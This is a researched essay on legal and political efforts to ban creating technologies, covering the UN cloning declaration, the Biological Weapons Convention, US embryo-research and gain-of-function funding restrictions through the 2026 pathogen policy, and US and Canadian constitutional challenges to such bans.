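In 2003 Costa Rica led the push for a total ban on human cloning, with a full draft treaty and dozens of co-sponsors. Belgium led the other side, proposing a treaty that would require every member to ban reproductive cloning but let each choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Britain had made clear that it would not join a treaty that outlawed research cloning.

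Neither proposal reached a vote. On 6 November 2003, in the Assembly's legal committee, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to postpone the subject for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Most supporters of the Belgian proposal backed the motion because they feared that Costa Rica had the votes to win. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

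The same two proposals came back in 2004, and support had hardly changed. Italy then suggested a non-binding declaration, and both camps gave up their treaties for it but argued about its wording for months. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Its main clause calls on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human ...".

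Supporters of a total ban could read the clause as condemning research cloning. A government that permitted such research could answer that it was compatible with human dignity and so fell outside the clause. Britain voted against the declaration and said it would not change its policy.

Some countries' votes did not match their domestic laws. The United States voted in favour, although Congress had passed no cloning ban. Canada and France voted against, although both had outlawed research cloning the year before. Germany, which had begun the process with France, voted in favour.

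### Where the deadlock resembled the American one

In both the US Senate and the United Nations, nearly everyone opposed cloning babies, but supporters of a total ban refused to prohibit that separately. Both outcomes also depended on an undecided group, 12 senators and the Islamic countries respectively, that preferred delay to choosing a side.

If Brownback had found 60 senators, his bill would have bound every laboratory in the United States, including those of its opponents. Costa Rica needed only a majority of governments to adopt a treaty, but the treaty would have bound only the countries that ratified it. Britain, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, where much of the research was likely to happen, voted against even the declaration. A treaty banning all human cloning would have applied mostly in countries that had already banned research cloning or had no laboratories for it.

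The partial ban should also have been easier to accept at the UN than in Congress. Congress was choosing one rule for the whole country, while the Belgian proposal would have let Germany and Costa Rica keep their total bans. They would have had to accept research in other countries, but they could not have stopped that by refusing to sign. Their refusal makes sense mainly as a matter of principle, because they did not want a treaty that appeared to approve of the research.

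President Bush's government would also have had difficulty ratifying a total-ban treaty. The US Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds of the senators present, which is more votes than a bill needs, and a total-ban bill had already failed there.

### The United Nations University study

In November 2007 the United Nations University, the UN's research institute, published *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable?* It counted more than 50 countries with laws against reproductive cloning, a large number for a technique nobody had used on people but a minority of the UN's 192 members at the time. Most governments that condemned cloning had therefore not made it a crime, and a cloner could look for a country without a ban. China relied on ministry rules until 2021, when it made implanting a cloned embryo a crime after the scandal over gene-edited babies.

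The study recommended a binding worldwide ban on reproductive cloning that would let each country permit research cloning under strict controls. It described this as the compromise most likely to succeed politically. If governments would not agree to it, the study recommended that they prepare laws to protect cloned people from abuse and discrimination, since someone would probably eventually clone a human.

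The proposal was close to what France and Germany had asked for in 2001 and Belgium in 2003. Supporters of a total ban had already rejected everything it offered, and there was no new emergency to change their minds. UNESCO's bioethics committee discussed the subject again from 2008, but the discussions did not lead to a treaty.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments had agreed on a worldwide ban on creating a technology once before, by separating the weapons they were willing to ban from those they were not. In the 1960s, negotiators treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies had little use for them and wanted to keep their chemical weapons. The Soviet Union resisted the split until 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. A treaty on chemical weapons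 took two more decades.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The United States modelled its lesser offence of 2001 on this wording. The ban covers development, so it applies before any weapon exists. Nearly 190 countries have joined.

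The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, which held one of those vetoes, set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, while it was joining the treaty and serving as one of its three depositaries. Biopreparat was a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

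In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In a 1994 study in *Science*, Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, had defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it.

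Inspectors might have had trouble finding it. The treaty permits work on vaccines and defences, which uses the same germs and much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have had to judge a laboratory's purpose from its scale and records. Members still spent years negotiating an inspection system. In July 2001, a few weeks before France and Germany wrote to the General Assembly about cloning, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

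## Withholding money: embryo research and gain-of-function pauses

Congress never banned human cloning, but the United States has stopped a good deal of research by refusing to fund it. A funding condition, such as President Clinton's 1997 order on cloning, is usually the fastest measure a government can take.

A president can, without a vote, order agencies to stop funding an activity, and Congress can do the same in one paragraph of a spending bill. Neither has to create a crime, so an agency can end a grant without persuading a jury that anyone meant to break the law. The agency can also tighten or loosen its definition of the activity the following year. A scientist who loses a grant may still do the work with money from another source.

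Whether that last feature is a strength or a weakness depends on why people object to the research. Someone who thinks destroying embryos is wrong may be partly satisfied if taxpayers don't have to pay for it, and scientists who disagree can carry on with private money. The same rule does much less for someone who fears that a laboratory will start a pandemic, since a virus that escapes from a private laboratory is just as dangerous.

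### Two budget riders

In 1994 an expert panel advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund some research on human embryos and, in rare cases, the creation of embryos for research. President Clinton ruled out funding the creation of embryos. In January 1996 Congress went further with a rider to a spending bill, known as the Dickey-Wicker amendment after its House sponsors, Republicans Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker. It bars the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, from funding the creation of human embryos for research. It also bars funding for research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more risk than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb.

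The rider's definition of an embryo covers one made by fertilisation, cloning "or any other means", so it avoids the gap in Britain's 1990 Act. Federal money therefore could not pay for the cloned embryos that Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team made in Oregon in 2013.

The rider also left room for federal funding of research on embryonic stem cells. In 1999 the department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, concluded that stem cells are not embryos, so the NIH could fund work on cells that privately funded scientists had already taken from embryos. Two researchers who worked with adult stem cells later sued, and in August 2010 a federal judge ordered the funding to stop. An appeals court let it resume within weeks and ruled for the NIH in 2011. The rider bars funding for research in which embryos "are destroyed", and the court accepted that the present tense could mean the ban does not cover later work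 on the cells.

Congress added a second rider in December 2015, months after Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos. The rider concerns heritable editing, meaning changes that a child would pass on to its own children. It withholds money from the scientists' regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rather than from the scientists.

A doctor who wants to test a new biological treatment on patients must first apply to the FDA, and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The rider treats any application for heritable editing as never received, so the 30 days never begin. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to read these applications, trials could have started by default. Nobody in the United States can lawfully start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, whoever pays for it, although Congress created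 no new offence. Privately funded laboratories may still edit embryos they do not implant.

The second rider works as a ban only because federal law already required the FDA's permission, so the same approach would not work for a technology that needs no licence. The rider also stops mitochondrial replacement, because the FDA treats that as a heritable change. Britain made an exception for mitochondrial disease and can allow the treatment case by case.

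Both riders expire with the annual spending law that contains them, so they are formally the shortest sunset clauses in this field. Yet Congress has kept renewing both, while Rhode Island and Louisiana let their cloning bans lapse. Each year's spending bill starts from the previous year's text, so a member who wants to remove a rider has to reopen a dispute in a bill that the government needs to keep running. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the gene-editing rider out of its draft, but the full committee restored it within weeks. In the cloning debate, those who preferred no law only had to block a bill, whereas blocking a change to the riders keeps the restrictions in place.

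### From a voluntary pause to a federal one

The American government has used five different arrangements for dangerous pathogen research since 2012, if the scientists' own pause counts as the first.

| Start | Measure | Work affected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Voluntary pause by researchers | Experiments on the spread of H5N1 bird flu | The researchers lifted it after a year |
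| October 2014 | Federal funding pause | 21 projects on influenza, SARS and MERS; the NIH exempted 10 | It ended in December 2017 |
| December 2017 | Case-by-case review before funding | Three projects by 2022 | The White House wrote a broader policy in 2024 |
| May 2025 | Suspension by executive order | About 40 projects, roughly half on tuberculosis | Still in force in September 2026 |
| July 2026 | Prohibition on federal funding | Work likely to produce any of seven outcomes | Agencies had to write detailed guidance by November 2026 |

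In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made a form of H5N1 that could pass between mammals. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, describes the dispute that followed. Many virologists defended such experiments, while other microbiologists joined biosecurity experts in criticising them.

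In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop this work for 60 days so that governments could discuss it. The pause lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published new policies on H5N1 and other agents in February 2013, a month after the researchers lifted their pause. The researchers could act quickly because their field was small and its leading laboratories all signed. But the agreement carried no penalty and covered only one virus.

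In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, they led the government to reconsider whether the benefits of some of that research justified the risks.

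On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that agencies would fund no new projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The U.S. Government (2014) acknowledged in the announcement that such studies help officials judge which germs might cause a pandemic. The pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes the review that accompanied the pause.

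Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports 21 paused projects. The terms allowed exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, the NIH's director at the time, said the agency had exempted 10 of the 21 by the end of the pause, half of them on influenza and half on MERS. Some of the MERS projects aimed to develop an animal in which scientists could test treatments. The NIH let nearly half the projects continue, which suggests that the original category was too wide but also shows that the exceptions worked.

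Officials had expected to deliberate for about a year. Meanwhile, Scientific American's *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*, an opinion article, argued that some experiments were too dangerous to justify. The government's biosecurity advisers disagreed, concluding in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a review system. It had lasted 38 months because the government had to write a document before lifting it.

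### Three reviews in five years

Under the new system, the NIH could not fund a project likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic germ until a panel in the health department had reviewed it. *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2022) reported that experts, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted stricter rules. By then the panel had reviewed only three projects. Two came from the Dutch and Wisconsin laboratories whose work had started the dispute, and the panel let both go ahead.

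The low number may mean that the system was lax or that very few projects met its definition. Outsiders could not tell which, because the panel saw only what the NIH chose to send it, and the NIH wanted to fund the research. Scientists interviewed for Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), by contrast, called the review slow and opaque, and said that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses. A system that reviews only three projects can still deter many others if scientists avoid proposing work that might need review.

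The system's other limit is that it may not cover research without federal funding. Boston University officials argued that the rules did not apply to a 2022 experiment there with a modified coronavirus for this reason, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. According to NIH, it merged four older documents. It covered research whose results someone could turn into a weapon and research that could make a germ more likely to cause a pandemic. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the rules would cover more experiments than before but fewer than a proposal from the previous year. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was much clearer than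 its predecessor but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

Lipsitch, with Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins University, also pointed to the gap in the policy that had left out Boston University's research. The three called on Congress to apply the policy to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens "regardless of funding source", according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

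The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave institutions a year to prepare for the policy, until 6 May 2025. The day before that deadline, President Trump signed an order to replace the policy.

### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis projects

The White House issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, in 2025, partly in response to the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. American agencies had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and some people believed the virus had escaped from a laboratory there, while others thought it had spread from animals. The order warned that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality" and accused the Biden administration of insufficient oversight. It ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern,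 including China, and suspended funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

Two days later the NIH announced that it would take no new applications for such research. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, withdrew the agency's notice on the 2024 policy, gave grant holders until 30 June to identify affected projects and allowed no exceptions. In July the NIH suspended more than 40 awards.

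Treatment Action Group (2025), a New York organisation that campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. It also reported that Matthew Memoli, the NIH's deputy director, had flagged 172 more awards to the White House for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis was an unexpected target for an order about pandemics. The bacterium spreads slowly, antibiotics cure most cases, and the disease is already common, having killed about 1.3 million people in the year before the suspensions. A laboratory leak could infect staff but would be unlikely to start a new epidemic.

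The order covered these projects because its definition of the research includes making a germ resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect. The NIH placed 12 of the 22 tuberculosis awards under that heading. According to Treatment Action Group, scientists in most of the suspended studies were looking for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. In some, they were trying to weaken it. The order was meant to keep scientists from making germs more dangerous in this way, but it stopped research into why tuberculosis is hard to treat.

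The order's definition also covered only research that could have significant consequences for society, which should have excluded many of these studies. NIH specialists seem to have applied this condition. Treatment Action Group cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had put nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies back on the list after reviewers judged them safe. The NIH did not deny overruling its staff. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, it argued that staff had been asked only to identify projects that could potentially meet the definition, and had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did.

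The NIH's position is reasonable for a pause of a few weeks, in which officials stop everything doubtful and then sort it, but it is harder to defend for one of more than a year. The point about antibiotics also has a limit, since infections with a strain made resistant in a laboratory would be harder to cure than ordinary ones. That is a reason to examine experiments individually, as the NIH did when it exempted 10 of the 21 projects after 2014.

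The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter complaining that the suspensions were far broader than intended and ignored reviews that the projects had already passed. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* said the terms were so broad that officials could use them to stop a high school biology class. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, welcomed the attention to accidents and misuse but said the order also threatened research the country needed for pandemics. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

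### The policy of July 2026

The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to replace the 2024 policy. They released the new one on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. The 12-page policy also replaces earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

Earlier rules, as described in Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), concentrated on altered germs that could cause a pandemic. The 2026 policy applies to any biological agent that can harm a living thing, and agencies may not fund research that meets two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

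1. increasing the harm that the agent does, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing the species or tissues that it infects;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
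7. producing an agent that has been eradicated or is extinct.

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. Government's examples are the uncontrolled spread of a germ, a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, and heavy losses of farm trade. Harm from the release of dangerous information counts as well as harm from infection.

Mirror organisms would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and some scientists fear that they could threaten nearly every form of life. Nobody has made one, so this part of the policy is a clear case of a ban on creating a technology, enforced by withholding money. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, no government had yet legislated against mirror life, and some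 scientists thought a ban premature. By contrast, the seventh outcome covers something scientists have already done, since a government team helped reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus.

A category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research falls between prohibited and ordinary research. It covers work that experts would expect to produce one of the seven outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not work where the outcome is possible but highly unlikely. Agencies may fund such a project only after a new independent body has reviewed it. The body's members are officials and experts in fields from molecular biology to law enforcement. It has 90 days for an ordinary review and 30 for an emergency, must publish its members' names, and must report its recommendations every year.

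The reviewers check that a project falls outside the prohibited category, not whether a dangerous experiment is worth the risk. Scientists must change their experiments if necessary to keep the project outside that category. Cambridge's rules on recombinant DNA, by contrast, allowed risky work under precautions. A footnote in the 2026 policy makes this difference less clear, because it instructs officials to weigh the benefit of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. The same virus study could be forbidden or routine, depending on how much weight an agency gives that footnote.

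All scientists who apply for federal life-science money must make the first judgment by stating in writing whether their project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. This should reveal more than the old system, in which the NIH alone chose what to refer. But if a scientist does not notice that a project is doubtful, an agency still has to.

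If a funded experiment unexpectedly begins to meet the definition, the scientist must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The funding bar of up to five years applies to institutions as well as scientists, and both can also lose current grants. The U.S. Government also wants every grant to make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly deceives the government to get money can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who sues on its behalf can keep a share. The policy can therefore use these penalties without a new law from Congress.

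Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so a scientist may use software to design a new germ that the federal government could not fund anyone to make. The White House has promised to set up a group to monitor the use of artificial intelligence in biology.

### Whether the agencies met their deadline

Universities cannot apply the policy until each agency issues detailed guidance. In *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised its guidance within 120 days. That deadline fell on 17 November 2026 counting from the document's date of 20 July, or on 25 November counting from the release. CIDRAP reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November.

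No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December. The policy is inconsistent about the deadline, because another paragraph gives department heads 180 days, which would run into January 2027. Universities have the same 180 days to set up their review committees, and they need the guidance to do so.

The delay in the agencies' guidance matters more than usual because the 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued it and set up the review body. NIH tied the paused projects to its own requirements in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused in September. A tuberculosis researcher whose work stopped in July 2025 has therefore waited more than a year for a decision on whether it is dangerous. As in 2014, the end of the pause depends on the people who imposed it, but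 this time nobody can apply for an exemption.

### The critics and the replies

Some people who had asked for stricter rules were not satisfied. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch, by then at Stanford University, as saying that possible ways of carrying out the policy range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He accepts the aim but objects that officials could read phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences" so narrowly that they stop nothing, or so broadly that they stop most work on infectious disease.

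Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, also doubts the aim. She told Reardon she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases. According to Huxiu, she also objected that researchers run experiments because they cannot always predict the results. This unpredictability is a problem for any ban based on outcomes, but not for a ban on a named process such as nuclear transfer.

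The policy partly addresses her concern, since it covers only substantial risks and refers doubtful cases to expert reviewers, but its penalties undercut these protections. A scientist can lose five years of funding for failing to recognise an unexpected result, so the safest course is to avoid any experiment that might produce one. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology feared the same effect. He did not want the policy to suggest that the consequences of doing research were a bigger concern than its public health benefits.

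Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defended the independent review body in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that funding agencies would no longer review their own work. That is a fair criticism of the earlier system, which referred three projects in five years. On the concern that the policy would chill research, MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* quotes him as saying that "the overwhelming majority of biomedical research" brings enormous benefits, and that the framework reserves the highest scrutiny for extraordinary risks. When he announced the policy, he presented it as the strong and transparent oversight he had promised senators at his confirmation hearing.

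If reviewers release the tuberculosis projects quickly, the new definition works better than the 2025 one, even though it keeps almost the same wording on drug resistance. If the projects stay paused, Gronvall's reading will look more plausible. Releasing them would not settle Lipsitch's other worry, that reviewers might let a dangerous experiment through.

### Florida and the bills in other legislatures

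A president can drop funding conditions that a predecessor imposed. Several legislators have tried to pass more durable restrictions, and Florida was the first to succeed. A law that Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May 2023 prohibits research in the state that is "reasonably likely" to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whoever funds it. Applicants for state or local research money must also disclose whether their project is research of this kind.

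Florida's law bans the research itself, but it is milder than Michigan's cloning ban, under which offenders can face ten years in prison. Florida's health department enforces the law, mainly by seeking court orders to stop the work. Few laboratories in the state did this kind of research, which made the ban easy to pass but limits what can be learned from it about the effects of such bans.

Wisconsin had far more at stake, because its state university employs the leader of one of the two H5N1 teams. Republican legislators there introduced a bill in 2023 to ban gain-of-function research on potential pandemic germs at universities and colleges. The university opposed the bill, which did not become law. A similar bill passed the Texas Senate that year but not the House. As with cloning, a state found it easier to ban work that hardly anyone there was doing.

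Congress has mostly relied on funding restrictions. A December 2022 spending law bars the health department from funding research on pandemic pathogens by foreign institutions in countries of concern, and the 2026 policy relies partly on that law. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky proposed the Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent board that could block federal funding for high-risk biology research. A Senate committee approved a version in 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it that year.

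Two House bills from 2025 would turn Trump's order into a statute, so that a later president could not simply revoke it. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, lists the first, introduced in June, in *US Federal House Bill HB3677* (2025) and the second, from July, in *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025). It expects the second to increase the compliance duties of private research facilities as well as universities. That seems overstated, because the order's restrictions apply to federal money. Neither bill appears to have become law.

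For research without federal money, the order only asked for a strategy to "govern, limit and track" the work, according to *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM. Fourteen months later, the 2026 policy promised that an interagency working group would explore regulation or legislation. Meanwhile, universities' annual reports should show the government how much of this work the universities do with private money, but the reports won't cover companies that take no federal money.

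A similar gap exists in the rules for companies that make DNA to order. The government wants these companies to screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* argues that the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science, and that Congress could use an existing text to extend it to everyone else.

Extending the pathogen policy would be harder, because Congress could not simply copy its definition into the criminal code. A university that is unsure whether the policy covers a project can ask the review body, and the worst penalty is usually the loss of grants. A private scientist facing prison would be entitled to know beforehand which experiments the law covered, and even experts disagree about that.

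## Whether a creation ban survives in court

No court appears to have ruled on an American cloning ban, so lawyers reason from cases about marijuana, whisky, fetal tissue and encryption software. Challengers can argue that the legislature had no power over the subject, that the wording is too vague, or that the ban violates a constitutional right. States have a general power to legislate, so challenges to their bans would mainly concern vagueness and rights. Congress must also point to a power the Constitution gives it.

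Opponents can challenge a ban without waiting for a prosecution. In April 2026 a federal appeals court allowed John Ream, an Ohio brewpub owner who wants to distil whisky at home, to challenge the federal ban on home stills, reversing a finding that he lacked standing to sue (Bloomberg Law, *Tax Code's Home Distilling Ban Is Lawful, Appeals Court Says*, 2026). A company or scientist could likewise sue as soon as a creation ban became law, and a judge could suspend the ban before anyone had enforced it.

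### Commerce and laboratory work

Congress would most likely rely on its power to regulate commerce among the states to justify a creation ban. The Supreme Court reads this power broadly, but in 1995 it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, and in 2000 a federal right to sue over gender-based violence, because neither law regulated economic activity. A university biologist who clones an embryo and sells nothing could challenge a cloning ban on the same ground.

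The government's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Two Californians used medical marijuana, as state law allowed. One grew her own and the other got hers free from her caregivers. The Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could still forbid this. It compared the home-grown marijuana to the wheat in a 1942 case, which a farmer had grown for his own use but which still affected the national market. Congress needed only a rational basis for believing that such activity, taken together, substantially affected interstate commerce. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, wrote that Congress may regulate "even noneconomic local activity" when a wider regulation of commerce requires it.

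That last condition is a problem for a cloning ban. The patients in *Gonzales v. Raich* accepted that the federal drug laws were valid and asked only for an exemption, a distinction that Justice Stevens called "pivotal". A scientist challenging a stand-alone cloning ban would argue that the whole statute exceeded Congress's power, as the challengers did in the gun case.

The New Atlantis answers that a cloning clinic would charge its clients, and that laboratories buy equipment from other states and could sell stem cells across the country. It cites an appeals court that upheld a federal law on protests at abortion clinics partly because the clinics bought goods from other states. The argument works well for clinics. Applied to an experiment with no customer, it would also justify the gun law that the Supreme Court struck down, since schools buy supplies from other states too. The government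 would have an easier case with pathogens, because an escaped virus can shut down commerce everywhere, and with companies that sell access to AI models nationwide. Its power over academics and hobbyists who sell nothing is doubtful.

Drafters can reduce the risk by limiting the offence to acts connected with interstate commerce. The House's 2001 cloning bill, quoted in Daar's *The Prospect of Human Cloning*, applied to anyone acting "in or affecting interstate commerce". This wording protects the statute as a whole, but prosecutors must then prove the connection in every case. The New Atlantis suggests that Congress could also withhold NIH grants from states that permit cloning, much as it once used highway money to get states to raise the drinking age. A treaty might help too, because the Supreme Court held in 1920 that Congress may pass laws to carry out a treaty even on subjects it could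 not otherwise regulate. In 2014 the Court avoided reconsidering that ruling by reading the federal chemical weapons law narrowly.

The Supreme Court may overrule *Raich*. An 1868 law makes distilling spirits at home a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the ban 11 days apart, according to Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States* (2026). The Fifth Circuit held that the ban raised no revenue and so fell outside the taxing power, while the Sixth Circuit upheld it as a way to prevent tax evasion. Ream then asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich* or at least clarify it, according to the questions reproduced in Berry and Cavedon's *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

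In October 2026 the Court took the Fifth Circuit case instead of Ream's, as the Justice Department had wanted. *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* (Kunzelman, 2026) describes the main dispute as one over the taxing power. The government had not argued the commerce power in the Fifth Circuit, as Somin notes in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, so the justices could decide the case without addressing *Raich*. If they do address it, one argument against the home-distilling ban would also apply to a cloning ban. The legal advocacy group CIR contends that the distilling ban simply forbids private conduct and, unlike the wheat and marijuana rules, is not part of a comprehensive regulation of a market.

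### The drug regulator's claim over cloning

The federal government may not need a new statute to stop cloned babies. In a 1998 letter to the boards that review research on human subjects, the FDA said that anyone who wanted to use cloning to create a human being had to apply for its permission, which it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". The FDA argued that a cloned embryo is a biological product and a drug once a doctor intends to place it in a patient.

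Critics doubt that an embryo is a drug or a biological product. Congress defined both terms with medicines and vaccines in mind, long before cloning was possible. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes as drug-delivery devices, even though the statute's wording was broad enough. Part of its reasoning was that Congress had already passed separate laws on tobacco. Since 2024 judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

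The FDA has had some success regulating similar treatments. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a clinic that grew patients' own stem cells and injected them back was making a drug, and rejected the clinic's defence that it was only practising medicine. Congress also assumes, in its annual rider on gene-edited embryos, that nobody may start a pregnancy with one unless the FDA allows it. No court has decided whether starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo also requires the FDA's permission.

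Even if the FDA can regulate human cloning, as it claims, its authority does not amount to a ban. The agency judges whether a treatment is safe and effective, so it would struggle to refuse cloning on moral grounds if the procedure became safe. It also has no obvious authority over a laboratory that makes cloned embryos but never places one in a patient. Its claim would probably be enough to stop a clinic today, but legislators who want a permanent ban, or one that covers research, would still have to pass it.

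### Why a flat ban was easier in Canada

Canada's constitution gives criminal law to the federal parliament and leaves hospitals and most medical practice to the provinces. The Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 banned some acts outright, including human cloning, and allowed others, such as handling embryos for fertility treatment, only under federal regulations and licences. Quebec thought the licensing scheme intruded on provincial powers and asked its Court of Appeal for a reference, in which judges answer a government's legal question without an ordinary lawsuit. Quebec conceded that the cloning ban was valid criminal law, so no judge had to rule on it.

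The Quebec court agreed with the province, and the federal government appealed. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010), four judges would have upheld all the sections Quebec had challenged, and four would have struck them all down. Justice Cromwell cast the deciding vote on each section. He upheld the rules on donors' consent, underage donors and the reimbursement of donors and surrogate mothers. He struck down the licensing of treatment, research and premises, and most of the system for collecting patients' information. Parliament later repealed those sections and closed the agency that was to run the scheme.

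A Canadian criminal law must suppress an evil through a prohibition backed by a penalty. A cloning ban fits this test easily. Even the four judges who rejected the rest of the Act accepted that Parliament had responded to a consensus that the banned acts were reprehensible. However, they saw the licensing scheme as a set of national standards for a useful health service. Four other judges replied that a criminal law may include regulations if its purpose is to prevent harm.

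Under *Raich*, an American ban is safer as part of a wider scheme of market regulation, while a Canadian federal ban is safest on its own. But the four Canadian judges who rejected the licensing scheme also required that the evil be real and the fear of harm reasonable. No one disputed that cloning met that condition, but a ban on a technology whose danger experts dispute might not. The reference also dealt only with the division of powers, so it did not settle whether a cloning ban violates rights under the Canadian Charter.

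### Vague words

A criminal law that people cannot understand violates the American guarantee of due process because it gives no fair warning and lets police and prosecutors apply it as they like. It also leads cautious people to avoid lawful work. In the 1980s and 1990s, courts struck down several state bans on fetal experiments as too vague.

Illinois made it a misdemeanour to experiment on a fetus unless the experiment was "therapeutic" to the fetus. The law defined neither "experiment" nor "therapeutic", and fertility specialists sued. In *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990), Judge Ann Claire Williams found that doctors used "experiment" in at least four senses, from pure research to any procedure new to a particular clinic. The bill's sponsor had defended the word with a dictionary definition that covered both demonstrating a known truth and trying something new. Amniocentesis, a test of the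 fluid around a fetus, had probably been an experiment in 1975, but ten years later the sponsor assured colleagues that the bill would not affect it. Williams held that a law is too vague when "the mere passage of time" can make an illegal act legal.

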